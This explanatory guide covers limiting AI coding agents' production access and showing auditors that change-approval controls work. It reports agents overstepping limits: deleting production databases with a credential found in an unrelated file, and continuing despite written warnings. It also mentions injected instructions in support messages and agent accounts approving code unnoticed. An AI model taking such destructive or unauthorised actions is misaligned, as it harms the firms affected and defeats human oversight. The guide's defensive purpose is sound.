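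The deletion at PocketOS in April also began with a credential that could do more than its owner thought. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete storage. The agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task.

Crane says the agent violated its written safety rules, but the rule quoted in his post forbids destructive "git commands", which arguably doesn't cover deleting a storage volume. Better wording might not have helped, since Lemkin's eleven warnings were clear enough and still failed.

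Railway, the company hosting the database, already delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers made them on its website. According to Abdelwahab, its API had no such delay, so the agent's command took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

### List every credential an agent can use

An agent running on Ines's laptop inherits her permissions and may find other credentials in files. Even a credential with few permissions can be dangerous if it lets the agent assume a more privileged role or read Pellam's password store.

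Pellam should therefore search every laptop, server and hosted service where an agent runs and list the credentials it finds, including saved cloud logins, database passwords, browser sessions, keys for configuration tools, and tokens for outside services connected to the agent. For each credential, it should record the owner, the expiry date and what the credential can change in production.

A credential's name doesn't reliably show what the credential can do, as Crane discovered. To check whether a credential can delete production databases, an engineer could create an empty one in production and try to delete it with that credential. The engineer should do this by hand, because an agent might delete something else.

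Suppose Pellam finds 60 credentials, 14 of which can change production. If it revokes 13 of those, an agent can still change production with the last one. Pellam has to revoke them with the company that issued them, because deleting a file from Ines's laptop would leave any copies elsewhere working.

Agents still need some access, and AWS recommends giving the tools that connect them to other systems a "dedicated, scoped-down credential" instead of the developer's own. If someone then gives Ines too broad a role by mistake, her agent doesn't get the extra access, as long as it can't find her login.

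### Separate production and make access read-only

Production should have its own cloud account, meaning a container for servers, databases and the permissions that govern them. In *How enterprises should separate development and production for vibe-coded apps*, written for the hosting company Northflank, Emeni (2026) calls for separate security boundaries, "not two branch names pointing at the same infrastructure". Grigorev had put two projects into one setup, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

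Backups need a separate account where neither the engineers nor the deployment identity can delete anything. Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control. An automated job also restores a copy of the database every night and runs a simple query to check that the copy works.

Agents should have read-only access to production by default. That is enough to find out why a refund is stuck, for example. If agents query a replica, a badly written query will not slow the live database.

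Read access still carries risks. If the agent can read Pellam's password store, it can find a password that lets it make changes. It could also disclose customers' details, especially if someone has hidden instructions in a support message. Pellam should exclude passwords and card data from what the agent can read, and hide names and addresses where the agent doesn't need them.

### Send infrastructure and database changes through the pipeline

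Agents can still propose production changes by editing files in the repository. For infrastructure, the pipeline would use Terraform to produce a plan, which lists everything the change would create, alter or delete. Martin should read that list as well as the edited files, because a one-line edit can replace an entire database. After the merge, the pipeline should apply the plan he read, or stop if production has changed since then.

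The job that produces the plan runs before anyone has approved the change, so it should use a read-only credential. Pellam should also turn on deletion protection, a setting that blocks requests to delete a database. Grigorev turned it on after his outage but noted that a command can still turn it off, so the deployment identity shouldn't have permission to do that.

Database changes should go through the pipeline as migrations, which are scripts that alter a database's structure or data. Some tools also remove dangerous commands. Madden (2026) says in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that version 8 of Prisma, his company's database tool, has no reset command. Removing the command is better than adding a warning, but an agent with the production password could still write its own command to delete a table.

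Refund limits and similar settings can be kept in the repository too. If Pellam needs changes to some of them to take effect within seconds, it can leave those settings in the configuration tool and require a second person's approval there.

### Temporary access

Sometimes the pipeline isn't enough. A database query might freeze and block every refund, for example, and somebody has to stop it. Pellam could handle the request like this:

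1. Ines names the database, the query she wants to stop and the reason.
2. Martin checks that the query is the one causing the trouble, then approves from a login that no agent can use. He can't approve if he gave the agent any instructions about the problem.
3. The access system issues a credential that can stop queries on that database and expires after 15 minutes.
4. The system records every command, and someone other than Ines compares the record with her request the next working day.
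5. If she changed a setting, she opens a pull request with the same change. Otherwise, the pipeline might reverse it at the next release.

Limiting what the credential can do matters more than limiting how long it lasts. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, so a token that expired after 15 minutes wouldn't have prevented it. A credential that can only stop queries is much safer, even if Ines passes it to an agent.

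Pellam also needs a way into production when the pipeline or the access system is broken. It could keep an emergency administrator login that takes two people to unlock, can't be used from any machine where an agent runs, and alerts the head of finance whenever someone opens it.

### Asking the same engineer or someone else

Many agents ask the engineer for confirmation before running a command. This differs from a second person's approval in what it can prevent:

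| Problem | The same engineer confirms | Someone else approves |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes an obviously wrong command | Often prevents it | Often prevents it, but more slowly |
| The engineer and the agent share a mistaken belief | Rarely helps | Helps if the approver checks the facts separately |
| The engineer is dishonest | No protection | The engineer needs an accomplice or has to deceive the approver |
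| A thief is using the engineer's login | No protection | The approver may contact the engineer |

Grigorev's case falls in the second row. He believed the command would remove only duplicates, so he would probably have answered yes to an "Are you sure?" prompt. A colleague might have asked for a list of what Terraform was about to delete and seen the production database on it.

A colleague could also have accepted the agent's reasonable-sounding explanation, so the approver needs to see a list produced by Terraform or the database, not just the agent's summary.

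Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name. But an agent can easily do that, and the one at PocketOS had already put the volume's identifier in its command. His other suggestions include text messages and email, which work only if the agent can't read them. A prompt on the approver's phone is safer.

Requiring a second person to approve every command would be a mistake, though. If each Pellam engineer's agent asks for confirmation 30 times a day, that makes 600 requests, or 30 for each engineer to review. At a minute each, these would take only half an hour of an engineer's day, but they would interrupt it 30 times, and most people would soon approve without looking. Ines can confirm commands on test systems herself. Once Pellam has closed the other routes, direct changes to production should be rare enough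 for a colleague to examine each one.

### Agents that respond to incidents

An agent that responds to outages needs to act faster than this. If refunds start failing at 3:00 in the morning, waiting 20 minutes for someone to wake up could mean hundreds of wrong payments. Pellam can approve a short list of actions in advance and give the agent a credential that permits nothing else:

| Permitted action | Limit | How to undo it |
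|---|---|---|
| Return a service to its previous build | Once, and only if the database structure hasn't changed since | Deploy the newer build again |
| Turn off a feature | Only features with a tested off switch | Turn it on again |
| Add servers | Up to twice the usual number | Remove them after two hours |
| Block suspicious traffic | 15 minutes | The block expires |

The list leaves out deleting data, changing permissions, writing new code, paying refunds and contacting customers. The card industry's AI guidance sets a similar limit by making an exception for defensive steps during an attack.

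Whether a change is reversible depends on the state of the system. Returning to an earlier build is usually safe, but not if that build expects a database column that a later migration deleted. Off switches have to be in place before an outage because, as paddo notes, adding one during an outage requires the kind of deployment the firm is trying to avoid.

The credential should work only while a monitoring alert is open, and for no more than an hour. Ines or an attacker could trigger an alert on purpose, so the credential must allow only actions that would be tolerable without a real incident.

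When a time limit runs out, the system should move to whichever state is safer. A traffic block can expire automatically, because leaving it in place would shut out customers. But if the agent has turned off a faulty refund feature, turning it back on because nobody answered would make the incorrect payments resume. The feature should stay off while the system calls a second engineer.

A program independent of the agent should check whether each action helped, because the agent may be part of the problem. For example, if the agent adds servers and the error rate hasn't fallen after five minutes, the program removes them. Automatic rollback can work at scale. According to paddo, the payments company Stripe released its payments APIs 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases. Stripe didn't report how many reversals were false alarms.

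Pellam should also let only one agent act on a service at a time, and stop it after three actions. In October 2025, two copies of an AWS automation interfered with each other. One deleted a network record that had just gone live, and the database service DynamoDB was down for nearly three hours. The cap is needed because an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and may make things worse, as Abdelwahab observes.

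Someone who neither set up the agent nor handled the incident should review what the agent did on the next working day. The reviewer checks whether the alert was real, whether each action was on the list and whether it helped. If the agent keeps rolling services back to earlier builds, the firm needs better tests before release. The reviewer should also look for people using the emergency route to avoid ordinary review.

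### One database change from request to release

The yen fix corrected how Pellam pays refunds, but the database still stores amounts in an `amount_cents` column. A refund of 5,000 yen appears there as 500,000, and the next engineer to use the column might repeat the original mistake. Ines asks an agent to replace the column with `amount_minor`, which stores each amount in the currency's smallest unit, so the same refund appears as 5,000.

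The agent works on a development database with invented customers. It could simply divide the yen amounts in the existing column by 100, but if that script stopped halfway and someone ran it again, it would divide some amounts twice. Paddo's advice is to add the new thing before removing the old one, so Ines has the agent split the work into six pull requests:

| Step | Can Pellam undo it? |
|---|---|
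| 1. Add an empty `amount_minor` column | Yes, by removing it |
| 2. Write new refunds to both columns | Yes, by returning to the previous build |
| 3. Fill in the new column for older refunds | Yes, by clearing those entries and starting again |
| 4. Pay refunds from the new column | The code, yes; payments already made, no |
| 5. Stop writing to the old column | Partly, because earlier builds won't find the newest amounts |
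| 6. Delete the old column | Only from a backup or another copy |

A payments engineer other than Ines reviews each pull request, including its database commands. The commands need review because some tools can mistake a renamed column for a deletion and an addition. Replit, for example, warns that it will drop the data if the user doesn't confirm a rename when publishing.

The pipeline applies the first three steps over several days. Martin then compares the two columns and finds that the script multiplied Chilean peso amounts by 100 because it used an old list of currencies. No customer has lost money, because Pellam still pays refunds from the old column. The agent corrects the script, and the pipeline refills the new column.

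In step 4, Pellam could refund a customer 500,000 yen instead of 5,000, and restoring the database from a backup wouldn't recover the money. The code should therefore convert the two columns to the same unit and hold any refund where they disagree. Pellam runs this check through one monthly closing of the accounts before it stops writing to the old column.

Step 6 is a single command:

```sql
ALTER TABLE refunds DROP COLUMN amount_cents;
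```

Two payments engineers who did not request the change approve it. Before they do, Martin restores the latest backup to a separate database and confirms that he can read the old column there. Pellam could also rename the column for a week first, so that any forgotten program that still uses it fails while the data is easy to bring back.

If Pellam keeps backups for 35 days, it can recover the deleted column for about that long. It would copy the old amounts out of a backup, because restoring the whole database would erase every refund made after that backup was taken. Once the last backup containing the column expires, the amounts are gone unless Pellam has saved them somewhere else. For two million refunds, a file of refund numbers and old amounts would take only a few dozen megabytes, so Pellam should save one before running the command.

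## Showing an auditor that the control works

Months after Martin approved the yen fix, an auditor may ask Pellam to prove that he did, and that someone approved all the other changes that year. The auditor wants to know whether the control, as Pellam designed it, would stop an unapproved change from reaching production, and whether it worked that way throughout the audit period.

Auditors call these design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. For companies listed in the United States, the main standard is *AS 2201* (2007), from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates their auditors.

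A control can pass the test of its design and fail the test of its operation, or the reverse. Suppose Pellam requires one approval but lets Ines approve changes that she asked an agent to write. Even if GitHub enforced that rule all year, Ines could release changes alone, so the design is deficient. If Pellam had a sound rule but an administrator switched it off one afternoon, the control would have failed in operation.

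An auditor often judges a control's design through a walkthrough, which follows one transaction from start to finish. At Pellam, that could mean tracing the yen fix from Ines's request to the first correct refund and questioning people at each step. The auditor may learn more by asking who approves refund changes when Martin is on holiday than by reading the written policy.

How long the control must have worked depends on the kind of audit. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor gives an opinion on internal control as of year-end, and a control may need to have worked for only part of the year. A SOC 2 Type II report typically covers six to twelve months, according to Accenture's *SOC 2*. If Pellam began enforcing approvals in September, the year-end opinion might still be clean, but a SOC 2 report for the calendar year would include eight months without enforcement.

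### Testing a person and testing a rule

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the strength of the evidence they usually produce. Asking people is the weakest and is never enough by itself. It is followed by watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again, which is the strongest.

If Pellam had no branch protection and trusted its engineers to get approval, they could fail to get it for any given change, so the auditor would examine a sample of changes. In *DevOps and Internal Audit*, Lucas and Lewis (2020) described how they did this as internal auditors at the insurer Nationwide. They typically picked between one and 30 changes, depending on how many the company had released, and asked for proof of approval at several stages.

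If GitHub blocks unapproved merges, the auditor can test the rule instead. For an automated deployment control, Lucas and Lewis would inspect the configuration, then check one change that met the requirements and went through, and one that didn't and was blocked. Protiviti (2022) recommends a similar pair of tests for a rule in the accounting software SAP that compares invoices with orders and deliveries. Two cases can be enough because the software should apply the rule in the same way to every change.

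That reasoning holds only while the rule stays the same, so the auditor also has to find out who could have changed it, and when. A successful test in December proves little about March if five administrators could have switched the rule off. Pellam should provide a list of everyone who had that power during the year and a log of every change to the rule. In a survey of more than 2,000 SOC reports, EY found that access accounted for 52% of the deviations in SOC 1 reports, which cover controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, and 40% of those in SOC 2 reports.

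Pellam's ten harmless tests already provide cases that the rules should reject. To use them as evidence, Pellam should record the date, the account and GitHub's response each time. The auditor may still want to watch a few of the tests being run.

Configuration tests can't fully test an approval, though, because GitHub can require Martin's account to approve a change but can't ensure that he reads it. The PCAOB expects auditors to check that whoever performs a control has the authority and competence to do so effectively. An auditor could ask an independent engineer to review 25 approved changes again, which would take about eight hours at 20 minutes each. The auditor could also check approval times, since an approval that arrives 15 seconds after Ines submits 400 lines is hard to defend.

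### Relying on last year's test

Suppose Pellam's software refuses any refund larger than the original payment. In 2026, the auditor tests this with one refund that should go through and one that shouldn't. In 2027, the auditor may be able to rely on that result without repeating the test. The PCAOB calls this benchmarking and allows it only if the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective and the auditor keeps testing them. The auditor must also verify that the refund check hasn't changed since the last test.

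Benchmarking the approval rule in the same way would be circular. Benchmarking is meant for automated controls inside applications, and it depends on sound control of program changes. The approval rule is part of that control, so the auditor has to keep testing it. Testing it may let the auditor skip this year's tests of many checks inside the payments software.

Pellam makes 250 changes a week, so its software isn't very stable, which counts against benchmarking. But Pellam can show from the code's history whether anyone edited the refund check, and from its signed build records which code it put into production. It also has to check the data the control uses. The PCAOB's example is an interest calculation that depends on a table of rates. Changing the list of currencies could likewise make Pellam's refund check fail, even if nobody edited the check itself.

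### The pipeline's tools come into scope

Under the traditional arrangement, an auditor could confirm that developers had no production access and pay little attention to their tools. At Pellam, though, whoever controls the pipeline's settings can control production. *Speeding Up Software Delivery With Effective Change Management* (Bass and Haskins-Hafer, ISACA, 2018) calls pipeline integrity "a proxy for SoD" (separation of duties) and recommends that the team maintaining the pipeline be clearly separate from the teams using it.

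PwC similarly warns that each element of a pipeline may now be an "in-scope system", with its own need for security and change management. It recommends documenting a baseline of every tool's configuration, rules, administration and access. PwC sells help with this work, but its reasoning holds for Pellam:

| Tool | What a bad setting could allow | Evidence for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | A merge without approval | The rules, their administrators and a log of changes |
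| Pipeline | A deployment from a side branch | Workflow files and the approvals for edits to them |
| Build storage | Someone swapping a build after review | Who can write to it, and a test with a rejected build |
| Cloud account | A second identity changing production | Every identity with permission to make changes |
| Configuration tool | One person raising the refund limit | Its approval settings and change log |
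| Tool that starts agents | A false or missing requester's name | Who can edit the stored names |

GitHub can supply an audit report on its own controls, but that report can't show whether Pellam turned on required approvals. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) also warns that suppliers' standard SOC 1 reports may not cover all the risks of agents that vendors build into accounting systems.

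PwC also points out that the approved route must be the only one changes can take. An auditor can't establish this by looking only at changes that followed that route.

### Start from deployments

GitHub's list of merged pull requests leaves out the changes an auditor should worry about most, such as an agent's direct edit to the production database. If the approval rule worked, every pull request on the list will have an approval, so the result will look perfect even if an agent made such an edit.

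Pellam should instead start with what changed in production and work backwards. Suppose it releases four times each working day, so that about 1,040 deployments a year carry its 13,000 changes. The procedure would be:

1. Export every event that altered production from the logs of the cloud account, the database and the configuration tool. Someone who can't change production or edit the logs should do this while the auditor watches.
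2. Separate the events caused by the deployment identity from all the others. For each of the others, find a temporary-access request that a second person approved, or an approval in the configuration tool.
3. For each deployment, use the signed build record to find the commit that the pipeline built.
4. List every change merged since the previous deployment, and find the pull request for each one.
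5. Compare the requester, everyone who pushed code and the approver. The approver must be someone else, must have approved the final version, and must appear on the staff list for that date.
6. Check which rules applied at the time of each merge.
7. Explain in writing every event or change that remains unmatched.

The first step finds changes that bypassed GitHub, and the fourth prevents a release from passing when only one of its 13 pull requests was approved. For changes that Pellam's policy allows an AI reviewer to approve, the fifth step should compare the files with the low-risk list and find the record of the later human check.

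Bass and Haskins-Hafer want firms to be able to trace each activity from beginning to end. They also recommend recording the pipeline's automated decisions, and the data behind them, in the change ticket. If Pellam does this as each change happens, it can run the matching every week and have Ines explain an emergency change while she still remembers why she made it, which is much more useful than an explanation written 11 months later.

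The query can be wrong, so the auditor should test it too. Pellam could make a copy of the records, remove the approvals from three changes and add one deployment that never happened. The query should report all four. Ines shouldn't prepare the evidence about her own changes, because the PCAOB tells auditors not to use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are.

### What a sample of 25 can miss

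Pellam makes 250 changes a week, or 13,000 a year. If 1% of those, or 130, lacked approval, an auditor who checked a random sample of 25 would have about a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of finding no unapproved changes.

| Share of changes without approval | Number in a year | Chance that a sample of 25 shows none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13 | 98% |
| 1% | 130 | 78% |
| 5% | 650 | 28% |
| 10% | 1,300 | 7% |

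A sample of 25 is therefore reasonably good for showing that people routinely ignore a rule, but poor for finding occasional failures. The auditor would need a sample of about 300 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 130 changes. A single malicious change has about a 1 in 520 chance of being among the 25.

If the logs were complete, a full query would list all 130. Lucas and Lewis count this kind of full-population testing among the benefits of automated controls with audit trails. A random sample drawn from the whole year can represent all 12 months, although its small size is a weakness here. Unmitigated Risk's blog post *Compliance at the Speed of Code* is unfair to such a sample when it complains that sampling shows only what was true at one instant.

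A list of 130 exceptions still needs someone to work through it. At Pellam, it might look like this:

| What the query found | Changes | What Pellam does next |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline wrote version numbers directly to the main branch | 88 | Confirms that nothing else changed, and removes the pipeline's write access |
| Engineers used the emergency procedure | 23 | Finds the incident and the later review for each |
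| Only an agent account approved | 13 | Has a person review each change, and finds out who created the account |
| An administrator had switched off the approval rule | 4 | Reviews the changes and questions the administrator |
| Nobody can find a reason | 2 | Treats them as a possible intrusion |

The largest group is probably harmless, and the smallest needs attention first. Bass and Haskins-Hafer recommend putting each emergency change through the standard process afterwards and examining what caused the emergency. If Pellam's written policy allows this, the 23 changes may comply even though nobody approved them beforehand.

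### An agent account that nobody disclosed

An auditor could easily miss the 13 changes in the table. Suppose an engineer created an account so that an agent could comment on pull requests, gave it write access and forgot to tell anyone. GitHub counted the agent's approvals, which looked like a colleague's. A sample of 25 changes would have only about a 2.5% chance of including any of the 13, and the auditor would then have to realise that the account didn't belong to a person. Comparing every approver with the staff list would find all 13.

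An undisclosed agent with its own production credential would show up earlier, in the second step, because the cloud log would list an identity other than the deployment identity. KPMG recommends a central inventory of agents with an owner for each. Pellam can compare this inventory with the accounts on GitHub and in the cloud, and investigate any mismatch.

An agent that uses Martin's login is much harder to find because every record shows his name. He is on the staff list and didn't request the change, so the match succeeds. Approvals at 4:00 in the morning or logins from a server he doesn't use may be clues, but an agent working from his laptop during office hours might leave none. Pellam therefore has to rely on prevention here. If approval requires Martin to touch a physical security key, the auditor can test that requirement instead of guessing from the logs whether Martin or an agent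 approved the change.

### A rule switched off for an hour

Suppose an administrator switched off required approvals at 2:00 p.m. one day in May and restored them at 3:00. The settings would be correct when the auditor inspected them in December. If Pellam saved a copy of its settings once a day, that day's copy would have only a 1 in 24 chance of being made during that hour.

GitHub's audit log would show both changes. Pellam merges about six changes per working hour, so it can list and check each one from that hour. In this example, two had approval anyway and the other four are in the table of exceptions.

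That works only if Pellam still has the log. It should copy the log somewhere administrators can't edit, and keep the copy for at least the whole audit period in case GitHub deletes the original sooner. Bass and Haskins-Hafer recommend restricting access to change logs, making it impossible to hide events, and sending an alert whenever someone may have bypassed the process. An alert would let Pellam examine the four changes that afternoon instead of in December.

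If the log for May has disappeared, Pellam can't prove that the rule stayed on. It can still match each change from May to an approval, which is direct evidence that somebody approved the change. The auditor should want this evidence as well as the rule's history, which shows whether people could have made changes without approval.

### How much an exception matters

The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time, so an audit doesn't automatically fail because of one exception, or even 130. The auditor has to consider what the exceptions show about the control and whether more testing is needed.

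For financial reporting, the most serious finding is a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material error in its accounts. A material weakness can exist even if no such error has occurred. Pellam therefore can't dismiss the four unapproved changes by pointing out that no refunds went wrong, which is usually an engineering team's first response.

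It also isn't enough that all four merges changed only help pages, because the auditor has to consider that the administrator could have merged a change to the refund code just as easily. A compensating control may reduce the severity of the deficiency, but the PCAOB requires it to be precise enough to prevent or detect a material error. An alert to the head of finance, followed by a same-day review of every affected change, might meet that requirement, but a quarterly meeting about software quality wouldn't.

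### What auditors have said about AI approvals

No authoritative body appears to have published a position on whether an AI reviewer's approval can satisfy a change-approval control. The PCAOB's 2007 standard doesn't mention AI approvals and wasn't written with them in mind. It refers to "persons possessing the necessary authority and competence", but it also accepts fully automated controls, so its wording is weak support for either prohibiting or permitting AI approvals.

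The closest recent guidance is COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). COSO publishes a widely used framework for internal control, and its sponsors include the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which sets the SOC 2 criteria, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The guidance is not a ruling by either body on code approval. COSO advises organisations to treat AI output as claims that need validation, and leaves ordinary change management to existing guidance. One of its examples is a programmer who uses AI to write code and then reviews it. Ines does the same when she reads her agent's work, but the example doesn't establish who should give the independent approval. COSO also expects AI to help check other AI, for instance by comparing the output of independent models.

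Audit firms have said more, but they don't all agree. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) lists "change request authorization" among the controls that AI may carry out. This is the clearest support for AI approval from a large audit firm, but it appears in a list of possible uses, which doesn't guarantee that an auditor would accept it. The same guide gives testing and approval by "business and/or IT stakeholders" as an example control for changes to AI tools.

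KPMG is more cautious in its 2026 paper on agents. It warns that agents can undermine separation of duties by combining previously separate roles, and that a flaw in a model shared by several agents can affect all of them at once. It recommends building in approval points and naming people accountable for important judgments. The paper is about financial reporting workflows, but the warning also applies to a firm where the same model writes and approves code.

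Logging the agents' conversation wouldn't solve this. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) says that structured, traceable communication between agents is "not a control" on its own and needs oversight and testing.

*AI for ICFR*, from another audit firm, Crowe, describes human review as still the standard for most current uses in financial reporting where AI output could affect high-risk areas. For structured, lower-risk work, it suggests that people might look mainly at exceptions. Crowe wasn't writing about code approvals, but applying the same distinction to them would favour a human reviewer for changes to refunds and perhaps an AI reviewer for changes to help pages.

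Vendors tend to sound more certain. hoop.dev's *How to keep SOC 2 for AI systems AI change audit secure* claims that SOC 2 "demands" control and traceability over every change, including changes by autonomous models, and presents the company's approval product as the answer. SOC 2 doesn't require that product or any particular way of approving an agent's work.

Even if Pellam's compliance tool accepts Copilot's approvals, the auditor still has to decide whether those approvals control the risk. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA vice president Carl Mayes says some audit firms rely too heavily on SOC platforms without applying the professional judgment that the standards require.

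In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on a forum run by the compliance software company Vanta, RK asks whether anyone has passed a SOC 2 audit with no human approver for some changes, and what evidence the auditor wanted. The question is unanswered. The post shows that at least one firm couldn't easily find the answer, and Mirage's agreement with its auditor shows that one auditor was willing to discuss a detailed policy. Neither shows how widely auditors accept AI approvals.

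### Testing an AI reviewer as a control

Even a willing auditor couldn't test an AI reviewer the way they would test a branch protection rule. Suppose the reviewer catches 61% of faults, as Copilot's middle tier does. It would probably catch a single planted fault and pass the test, despite missing many others. To estimate the catch rate to within five percentage points, the auditor would need about 370 separate changes with known faults. The result would apply only to the kind of fault tested, and Pellam would have to repeat the test after any significant change to the model.

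COSO makes the same distinction in general terms, describing generative AI as "probabilistic, not deterministic". It also treats prompts and thresholds as needing the same care as any other controlled setting. Pellam should therefore keep a history of the instructions it gives the AI reviewer. For each AI approval, it should save the model's name, the version of the code, the instructions and the recommendation. EY reads COSO's guidance as calling for evidence of how AI shapes judgments, as well as checks of the final output.

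The fixed rules around the AI reviewer are easier to test. An auditor can submit a change to a help page and another to the refund code, and confirm that the refund change can't merge without a person's approval. The auditor can also check that someone reviewed every AI-approved change by the end of the next working day. Pellam's case is stronger if it relies mainly on these rules and treats the AI reviewer as an additional check.

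Its written control might read:

> A person who did not request the change approves it before it is merged. For files on the low-risk list, an AI reviewer may approve instead. A person who did not request or merge the change then checks it by the end of the next working day. A manager approves every release, including those with changes that an AI reviewer approved.

Each sentence gives the auditor something to test, and none describes an AI approval as peer review. Pellam should show this wording to its SOC 2 auditor, its financial auditor and whoever assesses its card-payment controls, because one may accept what another rejects. It needs their answers before the audit period begins. If an auditor objects in December, Pellam can review the year's changes again, but it can't go back and have a human approve those changes before they went live.
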